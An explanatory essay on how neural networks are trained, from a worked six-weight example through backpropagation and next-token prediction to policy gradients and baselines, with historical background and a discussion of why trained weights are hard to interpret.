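# How neural networks learn by trial and error, and why what they learn is hard to inspect

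## What a neural network is and what training changes

An artificial neural network is a calculation made of many small steps of the same kind. Each step multiplies a few numbers by a few other numbers, adds up the products and passes the total on to later steps. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, play the board game Go and produce the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Programmers write a procedure, called training, that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs score well. They don't write the rules for telling a cat from a dog or for choosing the next word of a sentence. Those rules, if "rules" is the right word, result from the training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

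### The parts, in a network small enough to work by hand

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. Each weight sets the strength and sign of one connection. An input with a large positive weight raises the sum a lot, one with a negative weight lowers it, and one with a weight of zero has no effect. While the network is in use, the activations change with each input but the weights stay the same.

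Neurons are arranged in layers. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) outlines the standard picture. The bottom layer takes in outside data, such as the pixels of an image, each later layer combines the outputs of the layer below it, and the top layer produces an answer. The layers in between are called "hidden" because they are neither the input nor the output.

A small network might have two inputs, two hidden neurons (A and B) and one output that answers a yes-or-no question about the inputs. The arithmetic is the same whatever the question is. Neuron A has weights 0.5 and 0.25 on the two inputs, and neuron B has weights -0.5 and 0.5. Both neurons apply the same fixed function to their weighted sums, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. The output is A's activation times 0.6 plus B's activation times -0.4. For inputs of 1 and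 2, the calculation is as follows.

$$A = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 = 1.0$$

$$B = -0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 0.5$$

$$\text{logit} = 0.6 \times 1.0 + (-0.4) \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.4}} \approx 0.599$$

The third line gives the logit, a raw output score that can be any number, positive or negative. The fourth line turns it into a probability. A logit of zero gives a probability of exactly 0.5, a large positive logit gives one near 1, and a large negative logit gives one near 0. On this input, the network gives "yes" a probability of about 60%. Computing an output from inputs in this way is called a forward pass.

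Neuron B is active here, and it counts against "yes" because its outgoing weight is negative. If the inputs are swapped to 2 and 1, B's sum is -0.5, so its activation is zero and its outgoing weight of -0.4 has no effect. A's activation rises to 1.25, the logit to 0.75 and the probability to about 0.679. A weight can therefore matter a lot for one input and not at all for another.

The network needs the cut-off at zero. Without it, the two layers would be equivalent to one that computes 0.5 times the first input minus 0.05 times the second, and adding more layers would only produce another weighted sum.

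Training can change only the six weights in this network. (Most real networks also have one adjustable constant per neuron, which the example leaves out.) The wiring, the cut-off and the formula for the probability stay as the programmer wrote them. Raising the weight of 0.6 to 0.7 changes the logit on the original inputs from 0.4 to 0.5 and the probability of "yes" from 0.599 to 0.622. Training makes changes like this to all the weights at once and repeats the process a very large number of times. The gradient, a list of how much the result would change per small change in each weight, determines which way and how far each weight should move.

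### From six weights to a language model

A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which works as a running sum. The list starts out as a set of numbers standing for the token and its position. Then it goes through the layers, and each layer adds to it twice. The first addition comes from attention, a component that brings in information from the lists of earlier tokens. The second comes from a block of neurons much like A and B, only thousands of them, and this block works on one token's list at a time, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out. With $h_\ell$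 for the list after layer $\ell$:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{neurons}_\ell$$

In this formula, each component adds to the list without overwriting it, so at any depth the list equals the starting numbers plus everything that every component has added so far. Barez and colleagues trace this view of transformers to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The sum makes a model easier to analyze because it splits into one contribution per component, but a contribution may not mean anything on its own.

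At the top of the stack, one more set of weights turns the final list into logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this last step as rescaling the list, multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and applying a function called softmax, which converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax extends the formula in the small example to more than two options. With just two options, whose logits are 0.4 and 0, it gives the first a probability of 0.599.

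The two networks differ mostly in size. Large language models have billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. Researchers don't know how to pick good values in advance, so they start with random ones and have the model predict the next word in a huge body of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct word slightly more likely. This process repeats trillions of times.

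### The code people write and the weights they get

"The network" can mean either the program that defines the layers, runs the forward pass and carries out the training, or the set of weights that the program produces. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that people understand those lines and can teach students to understand them. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights, and neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt that they grasped how it tells a cat from a dog.

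Neural networks are hard to understand even when nothing about them is secret. Anyone who holds the weights can print out every one of them and record every activation on any input. According to Quanta Magazine, a neuroscientist would envy such data, but the numbers do not explain the model or let anyone predict how it will respond to a new prompt. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott writes that researchers know what a language model's training aims at, how the updates work, roughly what each type of component does and, for models with public weights, the final value of each weight. Without a special investigation, they do not know which of the model's behaviours depend on a particular component, or how. The popular phrase "grown, not made" conveys that engineers set the conditions but do not control the result. Trott has reservations about the phrase because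 it does not specify what people fail to understand.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that a short, clear program can produce a network that is hard to follow because most of the information in the trained network comes from the world rather than the program. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play without ever losing. Nobody has found a comparably short recipe for judging a position in Go, and a network that plays Go well has to store the game's complexity in its weights. Recognising objects is more like Go. A system has to store facts such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them, because no general principle yields these facts. As evidence, they cite attempts to shrink image-recognition networks. At the time, these could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers,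 and a person still could not read the resulting networks.

The argument explains well why trained networks are big, but less well why they are illegible. An encyclopedia is also big and full of incompressible facts, yet anyone can look up balloons in it, so the layout of the information must matter too. Scientific American reports that a network stores what it learned across the strengths of many connections, with no particular place to look it up. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording saw no intermediate language that could describe trained networks compactly. They thought somebody might still find one, and that a good one would let programmers write such networks directly, without training.

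In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small network to steer a Humvee by having it record camera images of the road along with his own steering. One day the Humvee swerved as it approached a bridge, and he had to grab the wheel. He had written the program and he had the weights, but he could not tell from either what had gone wrong. He found out only by testing the network's responses to many images. It had been using the grass at the roadside to find the direction of the road, and the bridge had no grass.

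### Where the idea of strengthening connections came from

The idea that success strengthens whatever produced it is older than computers. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, stated it for animals as the law of effect. When satisfaction closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and so more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort changes it more. Thorndike placed these connections at the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, where a stronger connection meant that a current was more likely to pass that way. Timing also mattered. He expected a cat to form the habit of turning a button quickly if this opened the door of its box after one second, but almost certainly never if the door took five hundred seconds to open.

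In 1949, the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a rule for how synapses change. As given in History of Information's *Donald Hebb Formulates the "Hebb Synapse" in Neuropsychological Theory*, the rule is that when cell A repeatedly takes part in firing cell B, some growth or chemical change makes A more efficient at firing B. Hebb had included a first version in his master's thesis about seventeen years earlier, according to Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*. Because the rule contains no reward, it strengthens the link between two cells that are active together whether or not the result is good, so it cannot by itself favour right answers over wrong ones.

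Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, suggested building a simple "child" machine and educating it with a reward signal that made the events leading up to it more likely to happen again. He noted that this definition of reward assumed no feelings in the machine. He taught one such machine a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for him to count it a real success. He also noted that if the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information reaching the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given.

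Two other remarks Turing made about learning machines in general closely fit modern neural networks. The first addresses the apparent paradox that a machine follows fixed rules, yet learning changes its rules. Turing replied that learning changes rules that are humbler and more temporary than the ones describing how the machine works. In a neural network, the program contains the fixed rules and the weights act as the temporary ones. He also remarked that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", while still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at each moment.

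The following summer Marvin Minsky, later a founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, got the money to build a machine that learned by reward. He recalled sixty years later that the Air Force paid a few thousand dollars for it and that Dean Edmonds, a fellow graduate student, helped him build it. It was the size of a grand piano and held 40 artificial neurons, which the two men wired together at random. In another interview for Web of Stories, Minsky explained that each neuron had a volume knob that set the probability of a signal getting through, and a capacitor that held a trace of any signal for a few seconds. When the machine did something its operator liked, the operator pressed a button. A motor then pulled a chain that ran past all 40 knobs, but a clutch engaged only the knobs of neurons that had just passed a signal. *Machine, Learning, 1951* (Akst, 2019) adds that the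 knobs turned in the direction that made those neurons more likely to fire in future. The machine slowly learned to get through a simulated maze. It learned some other things but not everything it was tried on, and after a few experiments Minsky decided that the theory behind it was not good enough.

People still explain training as strengthening the connections that led to the right answer, which nearly describes Minsky's chain and clutch. Much of this is true of today's networks too. Training changes the strengths of connections, and the output's score governs the change. A connection that carried nothing in an example is left unchanged by it. For example, when the inputs to the small network are 2 and 1, neuron B is silent, so the weight of -0.4 stays the same. But the explanation is unclear when the inputs are 1 and 2 and the right answer is "yes". Neuron B is then active and lowers the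 probability of "yes", so it is hard to say whether its connections "led to" the answer or what should happen to them. The next two sections make the explanation exact, first for a network whose trainer supplies the right answer and then for one that receives only a reward.

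## How a known right answer changes every weight

In supervised learning, the trainer supplies the correct output for each input. The network computes its own output in a forward pass, and a formula turns the gap between that output and the correct one into a single number, the loss. A second calculation finds the gradient of the loss, and every weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats these steps many times.

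The small network with inputs 1 and 2 illustrates all four steps. It gives "yes", the right answer, a probability of 0.599. The example also shows how the connections of neuron B, which counts against "yes", should change.

### Measuring how wrong the answer is

Language models, like most networks that choose among fixed options, train on a loss called cross-entropy. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the right answer.

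$$L = -\ln P(\text{right answer})$$

A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.693, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The small network's loss is -ln(0.599), or 0.513.

The gradient calculation starts at the output and works backwards. Let z be the logit, p the probability of "yes", and t the target, which is 1 if the right answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". When the answer is "yes", the loss is -ln p, and its slope with respect to p is -1/p. The formula that turns z into p has a slope of p(1 - p). Multiplying the two slopes gives the slope of the loss with respect to z.

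$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = -\frac{1}{p} \times p(1-p) = p - 1$$

When the answer is "no", the loss is -ln(1 - p) and its slope is 1/(1 - p), which multiplied by p(1 - p) gives p. The result for both "yes" and "no" can be written as p - y, where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - t$$

The output error is therefore the probability minus the target, here 0.599 - 1 = -0.401. Because the error is negative, raising the logit would lower the loss.

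*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the paper that made this kind of training popular, used a different loss, half the squared difference between output and target. With that loss, the output error has an extra factor of p(1 - p), so the small network's error would be -0.096. The factor matters most when a network is confident and wrong. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.01, the output error is -0.99 with cross-entropy but only about -0.01 with squared error, so a network trained with squared error learns most slowly from its worst mistakes. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a longer chapter on the same method, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote that they believed the factor helped to keep learning stable, because it makes weights change most for neurons in the middle of their range,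 which are not yet committed to being on or off.

### Carrying the error back through the layers

The output error shows which way the logit should move, but the six weights affect the logit by different routes. The two output weights affect it directly. Raising A's output weight by some amount raises the logit by that amount times A's activation. The gradient for an output weight is therefore the output error times the activation that the weight multiplies. This gives -0.401 × 1.0 = -0.401 for A and -0.401 × 0.5 = -0.201 for B.

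The other four weights are one step further back. Raising A's weight on the second input raises A's sum by twice as much, because that input is 2. A is active, so the cut-off passes on the whole change, and the output weight then multiplies it by 0.6. By the chain rule of calculus, the overall effect is the product of the effects along the route.

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p - t) \times v \times f'(s) \times x$$

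Here v is the hidden neuron's output weight and x is the input on the connection. The slope of the cut-off, f'(s), is 1 if the neuron's sum s is positive and 0 if it is negative. For A's weight on the second input, the result is -0.401 × 0.6 × 1 × 2 = -0.482.

Gradient descent then multiplies each weight's gradient by the learning rate, a small number the programmer chooses, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change as follows.

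| Connection | Old weight | Effect on the logit per unit of change | Gradient | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to output | 0.600 | 1.0 | -0.401 | 0.640 |
| B to output | -0.400 | 0.5 | -0.201 | -0.380 |
| Input 1 to A | 0.500 | 0.6 | -0.241 | 0.524 |
| Input 2 to A | 0.250 | 1.2 | -0.482 | 0.298 |
| Input 1 to B | -0.500 | -0.4 | 0.161 | -0.516 |
| Input 2 to B | 0.500 | -0.8 | 0.321 | 0.468 |

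All six gradients are computed from the old weights, and the weights then change together. A second forward pass on the same inputs gives activations of 1.120 for A and 0.420 for B. The logit rises from 0.4 to 0.558, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.599 to about 0.636, and the loss falls from 0.513 to 0.453.

The gradient alone predicts that the logit will rise by 0.154, slightly less than the actual 0.158. This prediction is exact only for vanishingly small changes, and it ignores how changes in one layer alter the effect of changes in the next. It gets worse with larger steps, so training takes many small ones.

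In a deeper network, a hidden neuron affects the loss through every neuron it feeds. Its error signal, written δ, is the slope of its activation function times the sum of those neurons' error signals, each multiplied by the connecting weight.

$$\delta_j = f'(s_j) \sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ji}} = \delta_j\, a_i$$

Here, w_kj is the weight from neuron j to neuron k, and a_i is the activation arriving from neuron i. The calculation, called backpropagation, starts with the output error and works down one layer at a time, using results from the layer above.

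Backpropagation's great advantage is how little computation it needs. We could also get the gradient by nudging one weight at a time and running the network again to see what changed, as when raising 0.6 to 0.7 moved the probability to 0.622. But a network with a billion weights would need a billion extra forward passes for one update. Rumelhart and colleagues point out that the backward pass has the same computational complexity as the forward pass. Backpropagation also removes the difficulty, described in *Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020), of telling how a change to one connection will affect the behaviour of a whole network with many layers.

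Several people developed the method separately. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa described the general technique for computing derivatives backwards in his 1970 master's thesis, and Rumelhart and colleagues credit David Parker and Yann Le Cun with independent versions of the learning procedure.

### Why a right answer weakens some connections

Training weakened two of the network's six connections even though the network already leaned towards the right answer. B's positive weight on the second input fell from 0.5 to 0.468, and its negative output weight shrank from -0.4 to -0.380. B's negative weight on the first input grew stronger, from -0.5 to -0.516. All three changes reduce how much B pushes the output away from "yes", either by making B less active or by reducing the effect of its activity. So "strengthening the connections that led to the right answer" describes what happened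 to A but not what happened to B.

More accurately, each weight moves in proportion to its effect on the loss, in the direction that lowers it. A's weight on the second input moved twice as far as its weight on the first, because the second input was twice as large.

If the right answer had been "no", the output error would have been 0.599, and all six weights would have moved the other way, about one and a half times as far. A's output weight would have dropped to 0.540 and B's would have gone to -0.430. The forward pass would have been the same in both cases, so the target, rather than which neurons were active, determines the direction of the change.

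Hebb's rule changes weights without using a right answer. Its popular summary, "neurons that fire together, wire together", is not Hebb's own wording, as IEEE's *Hebbian theory* notes. A common mathematical version changes each weight by the learning rate times the activations at its two ends. In the small network, with 0.599 as the output's activation, this would raise A's output weight to 0.660 and B's to -0.370. It would also raise all four earlier weights, making B more active even though B opposes the right answer. The probability of "yes" would rise to about 0.671 because A gains more than B, but it would rise by the same amount if the right answer were "no".

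The perceptron rule, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed around 1960, does use a target. It compares the target with the network's yes-or-no decision rather than with a probability. For a weight that carries activation a into the output, the change is

$$\Delta v = \eta\,(t - \text{decision}) \times a$$

where η is the learning rate and the decision is 1 or 0. Replacing "decision" with p gives the cross-entropy update for the output weights. The small network leans towards "yes", so its decision is correct, and the perceptron rule would leave it alone. *Perceptron Learning Algorithm*, an online tutorial, states this condition, that weights change only after an error, and therefore calls the rule a modified form of Hebb learning. Cross-entropy keeps pushing a correct answer towards certainty.

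A bigger difference is that backpropagation can also train hidden neurons, the ones between the input and the output. In a perceptron, according to Rumelhart and colleagues, the input connections of the intermediate neurons were fixed by hand, so those neurons did not learn what to represent. The perceptron rule is guaranteed to find a solution for any problem that needs no learned hidden neurons, but many problems do need them. The classic example is exclusive-or, where the output should be "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. Neither input alone is evidence for "yes" or "no", so no weighted sum of the two can separate the cases. Adding a hidden neuron that detects when both inputs are on solves the problem, but the training targets specify only the output, not what a hidden neuron should detect. Backpropagation calculates an error signal for hidden neurons without needing targets for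 them.

### The next word as the right answer

A language model learns by the same procedure during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. The input is a stretch of text, and the right answer is the token that comes next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. A passage of 1,000 tokens gives 999 predictions to score, and a transformer makes all of them in one forward pass, since each position uses only the tokens up to that point.

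The loss is still minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. With many options, softmax gives each token c a probability of e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. Taking the logarithm turns the division into a subtraction, so the loss for right answer c is

$$L = -z_c + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The slope of the second term with respect to any logit is that token's probability. The first term subtracts 1 for the right token only, so the output error for each token k is again the probability minus the target.

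$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k$$

Suppose a model reads "The cat slept on the" and gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, "sofa" 0.3 and "moon" 0.2. The text continues with "sofa". The errors are 0.5 for "mat", -0.7 for "sofa" and 0.2 for "moon". The update pushes the logit of "sofa" up and the other two down, and it pushes "mat" down harder than "moon" because the model gave "mat" a higher probability. Backpropagation carries these errors back through every layer, including the attention components and the lists of numbers that stand for the tokens.

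The update lowers the probability of "mat", even though "mat" was a sensible guess. Updates from other passages, where the phrase continues with "mat", raise it again. If "sofa" follows this phrase 30% of the time in the training text, the average error for "sofa" is the model's probability for it minus 0.3, which is zero when the model gives it a probability of 0.3. Average cross-entropy is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. These probabilities reflect the training text, whether or not that text is true or sensible.

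### Many small steps, and no reasons kept

One example is a poor guide to what a weight should be, so trainers usually average the gradients from a batch of examples, often called a mini-batch, and change the weights once per batch. Rumelhart and colleagues accumulated the gradient over every training case before each change, which was practical because their tasks had dozens of cases. They also described changing the weights after each case, which needs no memory for storing gradients. In their longer chapter, they note that the two methods differ negligibly if the learning rate is small enough.

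A mini-batch is larger than a single example but smaller than the full dataset. Its gradient estimates the gradient over all the data, with some random error from the choice of examples. If the examples are drawn at random, a batch 100 times larger cuts the typical error only to a tenth, so several noisy steps often make more progress than one accurate step that takes the same total computation. Weight changes that recur across many batches add up, while much of the noise from individual batches tends to average out.

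Examples in a batch can push the same weight in opposite directions. In the small network, a batch might contain the original example, inputs 1 and 2 with the answer "yes", and a second one, inputs 2 and 1 with the answer "no". The first example alone would raise A's output weight from 0.6 to 0.640. The second would lower it, because A is also active there and raises the probability of "yes", the wrong answer. Updating with the average of the two gradients lowers the weight to 0.578. The average loss drops from 0.825 to 0.808, but the network does slightly worse on the first example, where the probability of "yes" falls from 0.599 to 0.595.

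This step changes the weight from 0.6 to 0.578. The new value alone isn't enough to tell that two examples had conflicting effects on the weight, how large each effect was, or what purpose the compromise served. The next batch changes the weight again. A trainer could save every batch and gradient and trace which text moved which weight and by how much. But the record would not contain a statement such as "this neuron should detect the end of a quotation", because no step of the calculation produces one. Each step multiplies, adds and subtracts numbers that describe how the loss responds to tiny changes.

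Lillicrap and Kording report that, during training, practitioners most commonly look at the spread of activations and derivatives to see whether learning has slowed or stopped. These checks help them fix the training process but don't show what the network computes.

People can sometimes work out afterwards why a network's weights have the values they do. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to recognise whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. It learned to do this with two hidden neurons after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. For each hidden neuron, the weights on mirror-image inputs were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern produced a sum of zero. The weights on either side were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which ensured that no asymmetrical pattern could cancel to zero. In the longer chapter, the three researchers say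 that this solution was much more elegant than any they had considered. They came to understand it by studying the finished weights.

Rumelhart and colleagues also trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people and 104 facts such as who is whose aunt. It learned from 100 of the facts and then answered the other four correctly. One hidden neuron mainly distinguished English from Italian people, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The inputs and targets didn't include these properties, since every person had a separate input and a separate output. To make the weights of even this small network easier to read, the researchers had to shrink every weight by 0.2% after each change, so that only useful ones stayed large. They then had to interpret the result themselves.

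### Where the method slows or fails

Backpropagation multiplies slopes and weights along a route, and a long product of small numbers is close to zero. The logistic function, which Rumelhart and colleagues used for their neurons, has a slope of at most 0.25. Across ten layers, the slopes alone reduce an error signal to less than a millionth of its size. Unless large weights make up for this, the early layers hardly learn, which is called the vanishing gradient problem.

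The cut-off in neurons A and B avoids part of the problem because its slope is 1 when the neuron is active. But its slope is 0 when the neuron is inactive, so a neuron that is inactive on every example never gets an update to its incoming weights. Transformers are further protected because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the error signal always has one route back on which it isn't multiplied by a layer's weights.

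The starting weights matter as well. If A and B began with identical weights, they would have the same activations and error signals, so they would remain identical after every update. The network would then be no better than one with a single hidden neuron. If all six weights began at zero, every gradient would be zero and the weights would never change. Programmers therefore start with small random weights, as Rumelhart and colleagues did.

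The size of the starting weights can decide whether learning succeeds. Kolen and Pollack (1990), in *Scenes from Exclusive-Or*, trained networks with two hidden neurons on exclusive-or from many random starts. Failures were rare when the starting weights lay within about 0.5 of zero. When the range was between 2 and 4, from 5% to 50% of the networks had still not learned the task after 50,000 sweeps through the four cases. In a separate test on the simpler "or" function, they varied two starting weights in very fine steps. After 200 sweeps, the signs of the networks' nine adjustable numbers formed 37 different patterns, and nearly identical starts could end in different ones.

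Rumelhart and colleagues reported that networks very rarely get stuck in a poor local minimum, a set of weights that no small change can improve but that is much worse than the best available. They trained networks on the exclusive-or problem hundreds of times and got stuck twice. Both times, the network answered two of the four patterns correctly and gave 0.5 for the others, and more training only made the weights larger. Kolen and Pollack objected that failures were this rare because the starting weights came from a narrow range. Their objection limits the claim but doesn't refute it, because trainers can choose starting weights in that range. Kolen and Pollack themselves said that their finding did not matter to engineers who care only about getting a solution. It matters much more to anyone who wants to know which solution a network will reach.

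Extra neurons may help a network escape poor minima. Rumelhart and colleagues found such minima only in networks with just enough connections for the task, and argued that additional connections open paths around the barriers. Their student Yves Chauvin found that a network learned exclusive-or in about 245 presentations with two hidden neurons and about 120 with 32. Kolen and Pollack cite other researchers who saw learning slow down with more hidden neurons, and they attribute this to the larger number of competing solutions. We can't tell from such tiny tasks how a network with billions of weights behaves.

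The step size also has to suit the loss. Chauvin's network with eight hidden neurons needed about 450 presentations at a learning rate of 0.1 and 68 at 0.75, and learning became unstable at rates above 0.75. Sutton's *Two Problems with Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures for Networks* identified ravines as a particular weakness. These are places where the loss curves sharply in some directions and gently in others, so a step large enough to make progress along the floor bounces between the walls. Rumelhart and colleagues had already used one remedy, momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous change to each new one, so that movements back and forth cancel and steady movement builds up.

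Backpropagation also needs an unbroken chain of slopes from every weight to the loss. A neuron that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold breaks the chain because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite. The cut-off in A and B has a usable slope everywhere except at exactly zero, where the software assigns one. Next-word prediction keeps the chain unbroken because its loss depends on the probabilities themselves, not on a single chosen word.

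The chain breaks when a model writes an answer and a person rates it, or when a program plays a game of Go and loses. The choice of a word or move changes in jumps. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the choice the same, but occasionally switches it to another. The rating or the result of the game is a single number, with no formula to differentiate and no right answer to subtract from the output. Policy gradients, the subject of the next section, can still get a gradient from that number.

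## How reward alone changes the weights

Reinforcement learning trains a network without giving it the right answers. The network assigns a probability to each possible action, and a random draw using those probabilities selects one. A person or the environment then returns a single number, the reward. Training makes the selected action more or less likely, depending on the reward. A network that chooses actions this way is called a policy.

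The probability of each action changes smoothly as the weights change, even though the selected action changes in jumps. Policy-gradient methods therefore differentiate the probabilities and use the reward only as a multiplier.

### The policy gradient

Training should raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over many draws with the weights held fixed. With π(a) for the probability of action a and r(a) for its reward, the expected reward is

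$$J = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a)$$

Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient of J is the sum of r(a)∇π(a). Computing this sum directly would require the reward of every action, and the policy never tries most of them. We can get around this because the gradient of ln π is the gradient of π divided by π.

$$\nabla J = \sum_a r(a)\,\nabla\pi(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a)\,\nabla \ln \pi(a)$$

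The last expression is an average over actions drawn with the policy's own probabilities, so a single draw is enough to estimate it. The program draws an action, collects the reward and multiplies it by the gradient of that action's log-probability, which backpropagation computes. Any one estimate may be far off, but the estimates are correct on average.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the rule in a general form and named it REINFORCE. Each weight changes by

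$$\Delta w = \eta\,(r - b)\,\frac{\partial \ln \pi(a)}{\partial w}$$

where η is the learning rate and b is a baseline, a number that the rule subtracts from the reward. Williams proved that if every weight has the same learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of the expected reward.

The small network from the earlier sections can serve as a policy. On inputs 1 and 2, it outputs "yes" with probability p = 0.599. Suppose "yes" earns a reward of 1, "no" earns 0, and the baseline is zero. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the logit is 1 - p for "yes" and -p for "no".

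If the network draws "yes", the push on the logit is 1 × 0.401. This equals the supervised push, so all six weights move to the same new values as in the supervised example. If it draws "no", the push is 0 × -0.599, and the weights don't change. With these rewards and no baseline, REINFORCE amounts to supervised learning on only the draws the network gets right. The network draws "yes" 59.9% of the time, so the average push is 0.599 × 0.401, or 0.240.

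Neuron B again makes "yes" less likely, so a rewarded "yes" weakens B's influence, even though B was active when the reward arrived. Minsky's 1951 machine would have strengthened that influence, but the policy gradient adjusts each weight according to how it affected the probability of the rewarded action.

### What a baseline does

Subtracting a constant baseline from the reward changes individual weight updates but not their average. The action probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. The baseline multiplies that sum, so its average contribution is also zero.

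$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, b\,\nabla \ln \pi(a) = b\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The argument requires that the baseline doesn't depend on the action just drawn. It may depend on the input.

The baseline is usually the expected reward, and the advantage is the reward minus the baseline. The small network's expected reward is about 0.6, so a drawn "yes" has an advantage of 0.4 and pushes the logit up by 0.4 × 0.401, or about 0.16. A drawn "no" has an advantage of -0.6. Multiplied by the slope of -0.599, this pushes the logit up by about 0.36, so the network now learns from its failures as well.

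| Baseline | Push after "yes" | Push after "no" | Average push | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.401 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.039 |
| 0.6 | 0.161 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.0095 |
| 0.401 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 |

The variance measures how widely individual pushes scatter around their average. A baseline of 0.6 cuts the variance to about a quarter, so a step averaged over about a quarter as many draws is equally reliable.

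The last row shows that the expected reward isn't the best baseline. For this network, the variance is p(1 - p)(1 - p - b)², which falls to zero when b is 1 - p. Williams noted that the baseline with the least variance generally differs from the mean reward and is harder to estimate. He reported that in Peter Dayan's simulations, learning was only slightly faster with it than with the mean reward. Most programs use some form of average. The simplest is a running average of past rewards, while GRPO, a method for training language models, averages the rewards of several answers to the same question.

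Baselines matter far more when every reward is large. Suppose that "yes" earns 11 and "no" earns 10. The difference is still 1, so the average push is still 0.240. But without a baseline, a "yes" pushes the logit up by 4.41 and a "no" pushes it down by 5.99, and the variance is about 26. Whichever action is chosen becomes more likely, even if it is the worse one. Williams described the result as a biased random walk with some chance of ending at the inferior action. Any baseline between 10 and 11 makes every push point towards "yes".

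### Why rare success makes learning slow

In the small network, the supervised push on the logit is 1 - p, and the average push from reward is p(1 - p). The supervised push is therefore largest when the network is most wrong, while reward has almost no effect until the network already succeeds fairly often. At p = 0.599 the two pushes differ by less than a factor of two. At p = 0.01 the supervised push is 0.99 and the average push from reward is 0.0099, a hundred times smaller.

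The gap adds up over training. Suppose each step adjusts the logit directly, with a learning rate of 0.1, and averages over enough draws to remove the noise. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.5 then takes about 56 steps with supervision and 1,080 with reward. Starting from 0.001, it takes about 79 steps with supervision and about 10,100 with reward.

Noise makes the problem worse. At p = 0.01 and with no baseline, about 99 draws in 100 produce no push, and the remaining one produces a push of 0.99. A baseline helps little here, because subtracting the expected reward of 0.01 reduces the variance by only 2%.

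In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training on an image classifier. They used ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and started from random weights that gave the right category a probability of about 0.1%. Cross-entropy training, which uses the labels directly, improved the classifier steadily. With REINFORCE, which uses only a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, the probability was still below 0.3% after 1,500 steps, even with a baseline and a very large number of guesses per image. Tajwar and colleagues caution that the failure may come from training from scratch. On a pretrained model, REINFORCE did produce usable gradients, though they were still weak on hard inputs.

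They explain the result with the identity used above, ∇p = p∇ln p. Supervised learning follows the gradient of ln p and reward learning follows the gradient of p, so reward learning multiplies each input's contribution to the supervised gradient by p. *RL2ML* (2026) writes the same comparison as two weightings of ∇p: 1 for reinforcement learning and 1/p for supervised learning. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the 1/p weighting favours inputs on which success is rare.

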